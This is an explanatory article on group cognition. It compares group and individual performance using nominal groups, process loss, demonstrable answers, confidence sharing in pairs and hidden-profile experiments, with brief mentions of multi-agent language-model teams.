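# Group cognition: when shared understanding helps a group and when shared information hurts it

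## What is group cognition, and what must a group beat to count as better?

Group cognition is reasoning, remembering or deciding that several people do together, as when a jury reaches a verdict or a medical team settles on a diagnosis. Psychologists have compared groups with individuals since the earliest experiments in their field, and have found that groups sometimes do better than any of their members would alone and sometimes worse than the same people working apart.

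Researchers now ask the same question about teams of AI programs. A language-model agent is a program built around a language model, a system that produces text. The agent takes in a goal and the situation so far, chooses an action such as writing a message or running a search, and continues from the result. A multi-agent system connects several agents, which may use copies of one model or different models, so that one agent's output becomes another's input. In multi-agent debate, a common arrangement, agents read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds.

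Experimenters use "group cognition" in a modest sense. *Group Cognition*, a review chapter by Levine and Smith (2013), describes collective information sharing as something that can occur when people work jointly on a task, know that others are working on it, and have access to one another's contributions. That access can be as limited as a list of facts from anonymous strangers.

Some writers mean more than this by group cognition. Stahl, in *Group cognition*, a paper on computer-supported learning, argues that groups can literally think, and that conversation does for a group what the brain does for a person. The central case in Stahl's book *Group Cognition* is thirty seconds of talk in which five middle-school students using a rocket simulation reached an understanding that none of them had before. He denies that this requires a mysterious group mind. Theiner, Allen and Goldstone, in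 *Recognizing group cognition* (2010), also hold that groups have cognitive capacities of their own. One of their examples is the network of footpaths that walkers wear across a campus lawn, which comes close to the shortest possible network though no walker planned it. Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, replies that when we say a group solved a problem, we need only suppose that several agents brought about the result, not that the group is a further agent. The experiments do not depend on who is right, since a verdict is equally accurate whether we credit it to the jury or to the twelve jurors.

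### Two meanings of "sharing"

Theories of team cognition agree that members share something, but Poole points out in *Team Cognition, Communication, and Sharing* that the theories differ over what sharing means. The important difference for judging whether a group will reason well is between common understanding and common evidence.

The members of a hospital team deciding whether to operate may all know who reads the scans, who has the final word and what "urgent" means on their ward. This common understanding helps them work together. They may also all have read the same laboratory report, which is common evidence about whether to operate. If the laboratory mixed up two samples, five doctors who agree because of that report are no more likely to be right than one doctor who relied on it.

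Two technical terms describe common understanding in a group. A shared mental model is a similar understanding, held by all members, of the task, the tools and who does what. A transactive memory system is a division of knowledge among members, together with common knowledge of who knows what, so members do not all have to know the same things. For example, a surgeon does not have to know the pharmacology if everyone knows whom to ask.

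The research literature uses "shared information" narrowly, to mean facts that every member holds before discussion begins. Unshared information means facts that only one member holds at that point. If all three people on a hiring panel have read a candidate's CV and one of them has telephoned a former employer, the CV is shared and what the employer said is unshared. It still counts as unshared after the panel member tells the others, because the labels describe what members knew before the discussion. Experimenters have most often studied this with a decision task called a hidden profile, in which the shared facts favour a wrong option and members can identify the right one only by pooling their facts.

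Shared evidence also affects how members' errors combine. When people make unrelated errors, pooling their estimates tends to cancel the errors out. Bang and Frith (2017) explain in *Making better decisions in groups* that this often fails because people with similar backgrounds and sources have correlated errors, meaning they tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Working separately does not remove the correlation. For example, members of one political party will interpret new evidence in much the same way whether or not they discuss it.

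Talking can also make members' answers depend on each other. In an information cascade, people rationally copy earlier choices and stop revealing what they know, so a long run of agreement may rest on the first one or two opinions. Members may also withhold, meaning they state the majority's answer in public but give a different answer in private. In both cases the group hears less disagreement than its members' own knowledge would justify.

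### Five comparisons

Whether a group did well depends on what one sets beside it. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe each answer 100 multiple-choice questions alone and get 55, 60 and 80 right. On 70 of the questions at least two of them have the right answer, and on 90 at least one of them does. A fourth person, who receives every fact the three hold between them, gets 92. The three then discuss the questions and agree on answers, of which 74 are right. (All these numbers are invented.)

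| Comparison | Score | A group that scores 74 is |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 65 | 9 better |
| Independent vote | 70 | 4 better |
| Best member (Chloe) | 80 | 6 worse |
| Nominal group, with credit if any member is right | 90 | 16 worse |
| One person with all the facts | 92 | 18 worse |

Discussion in this meeting raised accuracy from 65 to 74, but the group still did worse than its best member. Which comparison makes sense depends on what one could have done instead of holding the meeting.

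The average member's score is the easiest standard to beat. It is the score the group could expect if each question went to one of the three at random, and a group can beat it by having its weaker members copy its stronger ones. The best member's score is a harder standard and sometimes an unfair one, since nobody may know beforehand that Chloe is the person to ask. "Best member" can also mean either the best over the whole set or the best on each question. Chloe is best over the whole set, with 80, but Ana or Ben is right on ten questions that she misses, so a group that followed whoever was right on each question would get 90.

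An independent vote is the majority answer among people or model runs that have not seen one another's answers. Comparing a group's answer with this vote is the most direct test of whether discussion helped, because the vote uses the same members and facts and leaves out only the discussion. The vote can also be hard to beat. Bang and Frith cite studies of skin and breast cancer diagnosis in which the majority view of independent dermatologists was more accurate than the best individual. But voting independently doesn't guarantee independent errors, since voters who have never met can all have learned from the same mistaken textbook.

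The vote is one way to score a nominal group, which is the same number of people working alone, with their results combined afterwards by the experimenter. How to combine them depends on the task. *Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) describes how experimenters in brainstorming research merge the lists that people wrote in separate rooms and count each repeated idea once. If anyone can recognise the solution to a problem on sight, it is reasonable to credit the nominal group whenever one member finds it. If nobody can tell a right answer from a plausible one, a vote is fairer, because no real group could be expected to match a nominal group that is credited whenever one member is right.

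The full-information baseline is the accuracy of one person or model that has all the facts the group's members hold between them. It matters most when members start with different facts, because it separates a failure to pool knowledge from the difficulty of the questions. If someone with every fact gets only 60 questions out of 100 right, a group that gets 58 has lost very little because its knowledge was scattered. But if that person gets 92, the group's 58 means that members never shared important facts, or shared them and it made no difference.

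In real data, as in the invented scores, whether a group counts as better depends on what it is compared with. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 text chats among small human groups, about three people each, working on a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each person answered alone first. The researchers scored answers card by card and took the average of the members' final answers as the group's result. While 63.8% of groups finished above their starting average, only 18.4% finished above their best member's starting score. Another 47.8% finished below that score, and the remaining third matched it.

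Some of that gap is arithmetic. A group cannot beat a member who starts with a perfect score, and since the group's result is an average, one person who stays wrong pulls it down. Still, the two figures would support opposite conclusions. In *Too close or too far hurts*, Meslec and Curseu call beating the average member weak synergy and beating the best member strong synergy. Tak and colleagues call these a weak and a strong "assembly bonus", and note that evaluations of AI teams commonly report the weak kind. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), a study of language-model teams, urges practitioners to test such systems against their best individual member instead.

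### Steiner's account of lost potential

The psychologist Ivan Steiner gave these comparisons a common form in 1972. He reasoned that if we know what resources a group has and what its task demands, we can estimate the most it could achieve. What it does achieve is usually less:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

Process loss is the gap between what a group could achieve with its members' resources and what it actually achieves. *The case of process loss in a variety of tasks* calls Steiner's view pessimistic because it holds that groups hardly ever reach their potential. Hackman and Morris later added a term for process gains to cover groups that exceed their potential.

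An example from Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck shows why a group's performance must also be compared with its potential. Individuals pull an average weight of 100 kg, and groups of four pull 105 kg. The groups beat the individuals, but nobody would recommend group work for that reason, because four people pulling separately would pull a total of 400 kg. The process loss is therefore 295 kg.

Weight-pulling is an additive task, in which members' contributions sum. Steiner's other task types have different potentials. In a disjunctive task, such as solving a problem, the group must settle on one proposal, and its potential is that of its best member. In a conjunctive task everyone has to succeed, like climbers on one rope, so the weakest member sets the limit and a larger group has less potential. In a compensatory task the group combines members' estimates, such as by averaging them, so that their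 errors might cancel.

On a disjunctive task, a group's potential is the chance that at least one member finds the answer. If each of *N* members has a probability *p* of finding it, and their errors are unrelated, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is one half, two members have a 75% chance and three have 87.5%. Adding a twenty-first member to a group of twenty raises the chance by less than one in a million.

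When errors are correlated, the true figure can be far below the one calculated from the formula. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, gave school mathematics problems to 13 fairly small language models and told them to answer before explaining. A single answer was right 34.3% of the time on average. If the mistakes had fallen at random, a set of thirty separate answers from one model would almost always have contained a right one. Only 54.4% of the sets did, because each model tended to fail on the same problems. Voting achieved almost none of this potential gain, because a right answer that appears once or twice in thirty does not win a vote.

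Steiner's equation is true by definition, because it counts any difference between a group's score and its potential as loss. What it tells us about a group depends on how we estimate that potential, and an estimate that leaves out something the group was given will mislead. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows how easily this happens with AI agents. On one set of arithmetic problems, thirty copies of a model debated and revised their first answers, improving by about 18 percentage points to reach 26.4%. Copies that revised without seeing any peer's answer reached 28.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. The second attempt accounted for the improvement, so the proper comparison was a nominal group that also had a second attempt.

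Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck mention a dispute about how to estimate what a group could do, and it bears on human groups too. The usual method assumes that members combine their contributions perfectly, so by definition coordination can only produce losses. Some researchers think this makes the estimate too high.

### Answers a member can demonstrate

When one member of a group has the right answer, the group still has to adopt it. Demonstrability is how easily that member can show the others that the answer is right. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin used it to distinguish intellective tasks, such as algebra problems, which have a demonstrably correct answer, from judgmental tasks, such as jury decisions, which do not. Levine and Smith call this the most influential classification of group tasks.

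Laughlin and Ellis set out four conditions for a demonstrable answer in 1986. The members must agree on a system for working it out, such as the rules of arithmetic. They must have enough information to reach the answer within that system. At least one member must know the answer and be able and willing to demonstrate it, and the others must be able to recognise it. Few tasks meet all four conditions, so psychologists usually treat demonstrability as a matter of degree. It also depends on the members, since a proof that convinces three mathematicians may not convince three novices.

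The conditions explain why the score of 90 in the invented example is a fair target for some tasks and unrealistic for others. A group that overrules Ana when she can prove she is right wastes a correct answer it could have used. But if she can only say that she feels sure, the others have no good way to tell that question from the many on which she felt sure and was wrong.

On purely judgmental tasks, the five comparisons may yield no score, and researchers then count a group as successful if it reaches agreement. But some questions have a correct answer that no group member can demonstrate, such as whether a defendant committed the crime or whether a forecast will come true. During the discussion, members can rely only on one another's arguments and the number of people on each side, but an outsider who later learns the truth can score the group like any other.

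## On which tasks do groups beat their best member, and on which do they lose?

Groups most clearly beat their best member on puzzles whose answers members can check for themselves. When asked to remember a list or produce many ideas, groups usually do worse than the same number of people working alone. On judgments that nobody can prove, such as which of two faint patterns was brighter, the result depends on how evenly matched the members are and whether their confidence is a good guide to their accuracy.

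### Puzzles with a checkable answer

In a letters-to-numbers problem, the letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in a random order, and the solver has to work out the code in as few trials as possible. On each trial, the solver proposes a sum in letters, such as A + B, and the experimenter gives its value in letters, say DG. The solver can infer from this answer that D is 1, because two different digits add up to at most 17. After each answer, the solver makes a guess about the code and learns whether it is right.

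*Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which individuals and groups of two to five people worked on two of these problems. According to The Psychologist, 760 students took part. Each group was compared with the best of an equal number of people working alone, so a group of four had to beat the quickest of four individuals. Groups of three, four and five all beat the best individual, and groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. Pairs did only as well as two people working separately, according to Scientific American.

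On such problems, members can see at once that a guess is wrong, so they don't have to decide whom to trust. The groups of three or more also proposed more complex equations than the best individuals did, which suggests that they sought more informative evidence as well as catching one another's mistakes. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) found much the same on cryptarithmetic, where letters replace the digits in a sum. Groups of three outperformed pairs, single solvers, and the best individuals in nominal groups.

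A right answer is harder to confirm in rule induction, where solvers try to find the rule behind a set of examples. One counterexample disproves a hypothesis, but a correct hypothesis may fit the evidence no better than several incorrect ones. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, an earlier study by Laughlin, four-person groups matched the best of four individuals at rejecting implausible hypotheses, but only the second-best at finding correct ones.

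Some studies that report a group advantage use a much easier comparison. *Correct Me if I'm Wrong* posed a problem about stabilising the climate, which 38% of individuals, 65% of pairs and 75% of larger groups got right. The members of those pairs had been right 52.5% of the time on their own. If their successes were unrelated, about 77% of the pairs should have contained someone with the right answer, so the pairs beat their average member and still fell short of their potential. (The gain from 52.5% to 65% was also small enough to be chance.)

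### When one correct member is enough

Laughlin used a set of simple models to describe how groups settle on answers. In the "truth wins" model, a group is right whenever at least one member starts out right. In the majority model, two thirds of the members have to agree beforehand. Discussion can beat a vote when truth wins, because one person can correct everyone else. According to *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion*, the truth wins pattern occurs on tasks with a demonstrable answer.

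The best-known example is the Wason selection task, whose answer is hard to find but easy to explain. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side? Many people choose A and 4. The right choice is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

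*Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) compiles results from three experiments on this task. In the first (Moshman and Geil, 1998), about 9% of people working alone solved it, compared with 70% of groups. The success rates for individuals and groups were 9% and 50% in the second experiment, and 20% and 63% in the third.

The first of these gaps is too big for "truth wins" to explain. If 9% of people can solve the puzzle, a group of five has a 38% chance of containing one of them, and a group would need thirteen members for that chance to reach 70%. Some groups must therefore have worked out an answer that none of their members had found alone. The groups did better than even a nominal group, which gets credit if any member is right.

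In Tak and colleagues' text chats, described earlier, groups rarely beat their best member on a card puzzle of this kind. The scoring, which averaged the members' final answers, may explain part of the difference.

A demonstrable answer can also spread without discussion. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* replaced discussion with competitive auctions, and people learned the Wason task as well as they did in ordinary groups. The proposed explanation is that auctions also pool information and give people feedback through their payoffs. In six studies by Mercier, Trouche and colleagues, reported in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, even specialists underestimated how much discussion would help on this task.

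### Arguments or confidence?

A member with the right answer may persuade the others by explaining it or merely by sounding sure. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tried to separate these two effects with a puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, the married Paul is looking at her. It is tempting to answer that we can't tell, since we don't know whether Linda is married.

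In this experiment, 22% of the Swiss students gave the right answer with a sound reason when working alone, and 63% did after talking in groups of three to five. Of the 22 groups in the analysis, 11 started with at least one correct member, and all 11 ended up correct. In five of those 11, a single correct student faced a group that agreed on the same wrong answer. In four of the 11, a member with the right answer was not the most confident in the group. Three other groups found the right answer even though every member had first said that it could not be determined.

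That record is perfect partly because the researchers excluded one group that had a correct member but still gave the other answer, because "married" and "not married" may not cover everyone, such as widowers. The exclusion seems fair, since these students had understood the logic.

Another of their experiments removed tone of voice and personal authority. People solved three short problems and then read a printed argument by an earlier participant. When people who had been wrong read an argument for the right answer, they changed their minds in 45% of cases. Nobody who had been right switched to a wrong answer.

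Confidence matters more on other problems. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, but so did seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong. Aramovich and Larson later found that the only member of a group with the right answer sometimes kept it to themselves because they were unsure of it.

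Multiple-choice questions may explain part of this. Someone who picks the right option by luck counts as a correct member but has no argument to offer, so one of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions for demonstrability fails. The problem is worst when there are only two options, as in Massolo and Traversi (2025), *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*. Argentinian students judged whether eight short arguments were logically valid, first alone and then in groups of four or five. Accuracy rose from 71% alone to 78% in groups. But when only one member had started out right, the group was right 27% of the time.

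Massolo and Traversi nevertheless conclude that the truth-wins model describes these groups best, because it fitted 79% of their answers and the majority model fitted 69%. But the two models differ most when only one member is correct, and in those cases the majority usually prevailed. In a second study, which used arguments about abortion, the majority model fitted better. The researchers suggest that members argued for their politics instead of the logic. Yet a lone correct member persuaded the group in seven of 17 cases, a higher rate than in the first study. There were too few cases to show that the topic made the difference.

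Discussion can also lower accuracy on questions with provable answers. One argument in the 2024 experiments by Massolo and colleagues had the premises that no actresses are writers and that some actresses are famous women, and concluded that some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true but does not follow, because the premises could both be true even if every writer were a famous woman. On invalid arguments with believable conclusions, people working alone were right 61% of the time and groups about 50%. A second study found a smaller difference in the same direction, which could be due to chance. Group members all believed the conclusion, so they had little reason to look for the flaw.

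### Two people looking at the same thing

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, studied how pairs decide when neither person can prove to the other that a faint pattern was there. Two people watched a pair of brief displays, each containing six striped patches, and had to say which display included a patch with slightly higher contrast. Each person answered alone. If they disagreed, they talked until they agreed, and then both learned which display was correct.

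The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, *s*, from how sharply their choices changed as the difference in contrast grew. A person with a high *s* can detect a small difference. The researchers then asked how sensitive a pair should be if the two people can share only how confident they are.

Let *d* be the true difference in contrast between the two displays. Each person perceives *d* plus random noise, with a standard deviation of σ₁ for person 1 and σ₂ for person 2. A person's sensitivity is proportional to 1/σ. In the model, each person reports their impression divided by their own σ, which measures how strongly the impression stands out from the noise. The sign of this number shows which display the person favours. The pair adds the two numbers and chooses a display by the sign of the total.

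The total is on average *d*/σ₁ + *d*/σ₂. Dividing each impression by its own σ gives each report a noise of exactly 1, and two unrelated noises of size 1 add up to a noise of √2. The pair's sensitivity is the signal divided by the noise:

*s*(pair) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2

The pair beats its better member when this is greater than the better member's own sensitivity. Rearranging the inequality gives

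*s*(weaker) / *s*(stronger) > √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41

Suppose the stronger member has a sensitivity of 10. With a partner at 8, the pair reaches 18/√2, or about 12.7, which is better than either person alone. If the partner is at 3, the pair reaches only 13/√2, or about 9.2, so the stronger member would have done better alone.

The weaker partner harms the pair's performance because a single confidence rating doesn't show how reliable the speaker is. Someone who sees almost nothing but noise will still sometimes have a vivid impression and say they are "fairly sure", and their partner cannot tell this from a reliable observer's report. If people could communicate their impression and its reliability separately, the pair could give the poor observer less weight. The pair's sensitivity would then be √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which is never lower than the better member's and is 10.4 in the second example. Sorkin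 and colleagues had proposed that model earlier.

The formula also assumes that the two people's noise is unrelated. If the same flicker on a screen misled them both, they would gain less from combining their judgments. With entirely shared noise, the same calculation gives a pair only the average of its members' sensitivities.

Bahrami and colleagues tested the prediction in four experiments:

| Experiment | What the pairs could do | Result against the better member |
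|---|---|---|
| 1 (15 pairs) | Talk, then learn the answer | Better |
| 2 (11 pairs) | The same, with noise secretly added to some displays | Better when both had equal noise, no reliable gain when one had more |
| 3 (14 pairs) | See each other's choice without talking, then learn the answer | No better |
| 4 (11 pairs) | Talk, without learning the answer | Better |

In the second experiment, when the weaker member had less than 0.4 times the stronger member's sensitivity, the pair usually did worse than its better member, as the formula predicts. The model in which people communicate their impression and its reliability separately overestimated how well unequal pairs would do. The third and fourth experiments indicate that pairs had to talk to get the gain, but did not need to be told the right answer.

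### Later work on collective loss

In the second of those experiments, the extra noise switched between the partners at random, so neither could learn whom to trust. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, instead used a preliminary test to identify the less sensitive member of each pair and gave that person the noisy display throughout. Although the partners learned after every trial who had been right, pairs who talked still did significantly worse than their better member.

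Fifteen other pairs had the same inequality between members but could not speak. Each member moved a marker along a line to show their choice and confidence, then saw the other's marker. These pairs did no worse than their better member. The researchers suspect that people who talk tend to assume their partner's opinion is about as reliable as their own, or feel obliged to treat it that way.

Talking can work better than rating confidence. When both partners saw equally clear displays, pairs who only talked did best, and making them also rate their confidence with the marker reduced their advantage. The researchers suggest that the rating takes attention away from the conversation. All participants were men who knew their partner, so other pairs may behave differently.

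Misleading confidence can also make a pair lose accuracy, as unequal eyesight does. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* reviews experiments by Koriat in which pairs kept relying on confidence when it pointed to the wrong answer, and so did worse together than apart. It also describes a finding by Fusaroli and colleagues that partners come to use similar words for how sure they are, and that the pairs who do so most gain most in accuracy. Partners may not need words, since *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* applies the same formula to partners who communicate by touch.

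### Real groups against a weighted vote

A simple majority vote counts a guess as much as a near-certainty, so a group can beat it just by listening to whoever has better grounds. A fairer test gives the vote the same information. In confidence-weighted majority voting, each person reports a probability *c* of being right, and the vote gets the weight

*w* = log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

The option with the greater total weight wins. If members' errors are unrelated and their confidence is accurate, no other way of combining the votes does better.

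Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, illustrate the method with three students judging a criminal case. One is 76% sure the suspect is innocent, and the other two are each 51% sure the suspect is guilty. By simple majority, the group would choose guilty. Weighted by confidence, the innocent vote counts for 1.15 and each guilty vote for 0.04, so the group chooses innocent, with a combined confidence of 75%.

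They then compared real discussions with both kinds of vote. The three members of a group each watched a different rapid sequence of red and blue disks. The same coin had produced all three sequences, and the members had to decide whether it was fair or came up red 60% of the time. Before the group talked, each member gave an answer and a confidence rating alone.

Real groups were right on 76.2% of trials, the weighted vote also on 76.2%, and the simple majority on 66.7%. The researchers counted an answer as right if it matched what all the disks together implied, so someone who saw every disk and calculated perfectly would have scored 100%. By talking, groups therefore did about as well as one could using the members' own ratings, but much worse than the full evidence allowed.

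The study had only seven groups, with twelve trials each, and the researchers designed half of the trials to make the two votes disagree. The ten-point gap would be smaller on questions where the most confident person usually sides with the majority. The groups seemed to give confident members less extra weight than the formula would, but the evidence for this was inconclusive. The groups were clearly underconfident in their joint answers.

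A vote weighted by accurate probabilities should do at least as well as the best member, yet Bahrami's unequal pairs did worse because their confidence didn't accurately reflect their chances of being right. A poor observer who knew his chances would rarely claim to be more than slightly sure, so the formula would give him little weight. In Bahrami's model, he instead reports how vivid the impression was relative to his own usual noise, which overstates his chances compared with his partner's. Weighting by confidence works in Meyen's experiment partly because people judge their chances fairly well on that task.

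Real groups may sometimes do better than the weighted vote. Meyen and colleagues cite a study by Hautz and colleagues in which pairs outperformed the weighted vote, which for a pair means following the more confident person. This could happen because members learn from each other as they talk, an improvement that a vote on answers collected before the discussion cannot include. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, in *Why groups perform better than individuals at quantitative judgment tasks*, argue that groups often beat their average member on numerical estimates because of this learning, and that researchers have been too quick to credit groups with giving their experts more weight.

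### Remembering and producing ideas

The natural comparison for a group's recall or brainstorming is the merged list of a nominal group, which is the same number of people working alone. Merging lists takes almost no effort, so a meeting is only worth holding for these tasks if it produces more than the merged list, and it usually produces less.

Psychologists call this shortfall in recall collaborative inhibition. It arises when one member's cues disrupt another's retrieval. One person may be trying to recall all the animals on a list while another recalls the words in the order they were presented. When the second person calls out "hammer", the first loses their place and may never get to "otter".

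Brainstorming groups have a similar problem because only one person can speak at a time. While the others wait, they may forget an idea or decide that it isn't worth mentioning. Psychologists call this loss production blocking, and Diehl and Stroebe studied it in 1987.

Groups solving a puzzle also have to take turns, but they need only one correct solution, and a member who interrupts to point out an error saves everyone time. Recall and brainstorming groups are scored on their whole list, so every item lost to an interruption lowers the score.

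### Are some groups better at everything?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a general intelligence factor. In 2010, Woolley and colleagues proposed a similar factor for groups, called collective intelligence. If it exists, groups that do well on one task will tend to do well on others.

A high score on this factor would mean a group does better than other groups, but not necessarily better than its own best member or a nominal group of the same people. The score therefore cannot replace the comparisons above.

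Researchers still dispute the factor. Credé and Howardson raised statistical objections to it, and Riedl and colleagues published a larger reanalysis in 2021. Even a reliable correlation among tasks would not show how much of it comes from the members' own ability and how much from the way they work together.

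## Why do groups overlook what only one member knows?

In most of the tasks described so far, members had the same facts and had to reason well about them. But members of hospital teams and hiring panels often start with different facts, and pooling them is one of the main reasons to meet. Experiments since 1985 have found that such groups talk mostly about what everyone already knew and usually choose the option those facts favour. The two best-supported causes are that a fact several people know has more chances to come up, and that members have usually formed a preference from the shared facts before they hear anything new.

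### A hidden profile in numbers

*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert, 2018) gives a small example of a hidden profile. Three judges must choose between two candidates, A and B. All three know A's three bad points and B's three good points. Each judge also knows two of A's six good points and two of B's six bad points, which the other judges don't know.

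| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 6 good, 3 bad | 3 good, 6 bad |
| What each judge knows | 2 good, 3 bad | 3 good, 2 bad |

Each judge reasonably prefers B, so a vote elects B unanimously. Weighting the votes by confidence changes nothing, because every judge favors B. Adding up the judges' tallies doesn't help either, because it counts each of the three shared bad points three times, giving A six good points and nine bad ones. To discover that A is better, the judges have to exchange the individual facts and notice when two of them are reporting the same one.

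The best member of this group is as wrong as the average member, so the judges cannot do well by working out whom to trust. Only the full-information baseline shows how well they could have done.

### The first experiment

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked university students to choose a student body president from three invented candidates. Each candidate had 16 attributes, which other students had rated beforehand. Candidate A had eight good attributes, four neutral and four bad, while B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad.

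Students read about the candidates, privately stated a preference and handed back their sheets. They wrote down what they remembered and then met in groups of four to decide. The experimenters had told them that other members might have information they lacked.

In some groups, every student had read all the facts. In others, each member read only ten facts about each candidate. These included all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, and all four of B's good points but only one of the four bad ones. Together, the four members still had every fact. In a third set of groups, members were missing the same facts about A, but what they read about B and C led two members to favor B and two to favor C. Stasser and Titus expected this disagreement to produce a more thorough discussion.

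| What members read | Members preferring A before discussion | Members preferring A afterwards | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Partial facts favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Partial facts favouring B or C | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Discussion strengthened the preferences members already had. Among students given partial facts that favoured B, support for B rose from 61% to 75%. Disagreement between supporters of B and C did not help A either, though later researchers found other kinds of dissent more helpful.

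Only seven of the 38 groups with partial facts chose A, and all seven included at least two members who had preferred A from the start. Of all 56 groups, 52 chose a candidate who had led or tied for the lead before anyone spoke.

After the discussion, students again wrote down everything they remembered. Those who had been given only some of the facts had mostly not read the winner's bad points, so if they had informed one another, they should have remembered many more of these than before. They didn't, but they did remember more of the winner's good points, which most of them had already read.

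Nobody could prove that A was the right choice. A was "best" only by other students' ratings, and a third of the students who had read everything preferred someone else at first. But this uncertainty applied to all the groups, so it cannot explain why the share choosing A fell from 83% to 18% when the facts were divided among members.

### More people who know, more chances to hear

Stasser and Titus proposed that members mention only some of what they know, so a discussion is a sample of the group's information. The sample favours shared facts even if no member does. Suppose that everyone who holds a fact has the same probability *p* of mentioning it, independently of the others. The probability that a fact held by *n* members comes up then has the same form as the chance, given earlier, that at least one member of a group solves a problem:

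1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each member of a group of four independently has a 0.3 chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact all four know has a 0.76 chance of coming up, and a fact only one knows has a 0.30 chance.

In the groups whose partial facts favoured B, these numbers mean that members would hear, on average, three of A's four bad points but only 2.4 of its eight good ones. They would hear three of B's four good points but only 1.2 of its four bad ones. B would still look better, even to members who judged everything they heard without bias.

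The imbalance shrinks as members mention more of what they know. At *p* = 0.9, a shared fact is almost certain to come up, and an unshared fact has a 90% chance, so the group would hear roughly seven of A's good points.

Physicians also favor information they all have. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998) gave three-person teams of physicians two hypothetical cases. All three members received some of the same facts about each patient, and the rest were divided among them. The teams were more likely to mention the shared facts, and mentioned them earlier. Teams that pooled more of the unshared facts made more accurate diagnoses, but pooling more of the shared facts made no difference. Larson, Christensen, Abbott and Franz had already found in 1996 that medical teams discuss shared information more readily.

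### Settling on what members already think

The formula describes which facts come up, but a group may decide without relying much on them. Members can compare their preferences and settle on the most popular one or a compromise.

In Gigone and Hastie's *The Common Knowledge Effect* (1993), members of three-person groups read short descriptions of students and estimated their course grades, first alone and then together. A fact influenced the group's estimate more if all three members had known it beforehand than if only one had, a pattern called the common knowledge effect. But the effect disappeared when the researchers accounted for the members' individual estimates, which suggests that facts affected the group through the opinions members had formed before talking.

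This effect can occur without any discussion. Suppose that learning about a student's poor attendance lowers a person's estimate by six points, and that a group of three averages its members' estimates. The group's estimate falls by six points if all three members know about the attendance, but by only two if one member knows. Gigone and Hastie's groups were no more accurate than the average of their members' estimates, and members did not notice that shared facts were counting for more.

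Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of the groups' decisions depended not only on members' earlier preferences but also on how many unshared facts they discussed. The amount of shared information they discussed had no effect. Going over familiar facts therefore seems to do harm mainly by using up time in which members could have mentioned something new.

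### Hearing the facts after making a choice

Even when members mention every fact, they may judge new facts by whether these fit the choice they have already made. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, tested this with individuals instead of groups. Participants first read some of the information about a hiring decision, then read the record of a discussion that included every fact. When the first information was misleading, most still did not choose the right candidate. They had rated facts that supported their first choice as better information than facts that contradicted it.

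People may do this without meaning to. We look more closely at facts that contradict what we believe, and a closer look tends to turn up weaknesses.

In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2010), participants chose among three applicants for a professorship using lists of facts, without even a record of a discussion.

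| What participants did | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Read one misleading list, chose, then read two more lists and chose again | 25% of 16 people |
| Read the same three lists before making any choice | 78% of 18 people |
| Read one list containing every fact once | 87% of 15 people |
| Read one misleading list each, chose, then discussed in threes | 7% of 15 groups |
| Read every fact, chose, then discussed in threes | 100% of 5 groups |

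Choosing after the first of three lists cut people's accuracy from 78% to 25%, even though everyone who read the lists had the same information and as much time as they needed to study it. Real groups were right only 7% of the time, but there were so few groups that the difference between 7% and 25% could be chance.

Faulmüller and colleagues conclude that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason alone, even if they exchanged every fact. That is about the failure rate we would expect if a single correct member could persuade the rest. If each of three members has a 25% chance of being right, 58% of groups will contain someone who is, and the other 42% will fail. But in Stasser and Titus's experiment, the most popular candidate nearly always won. If groups follow their majority, only 16% would get the right answer, close to the one group in 15 that did. On that assumption, members'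 early choices could explain most of the failure.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

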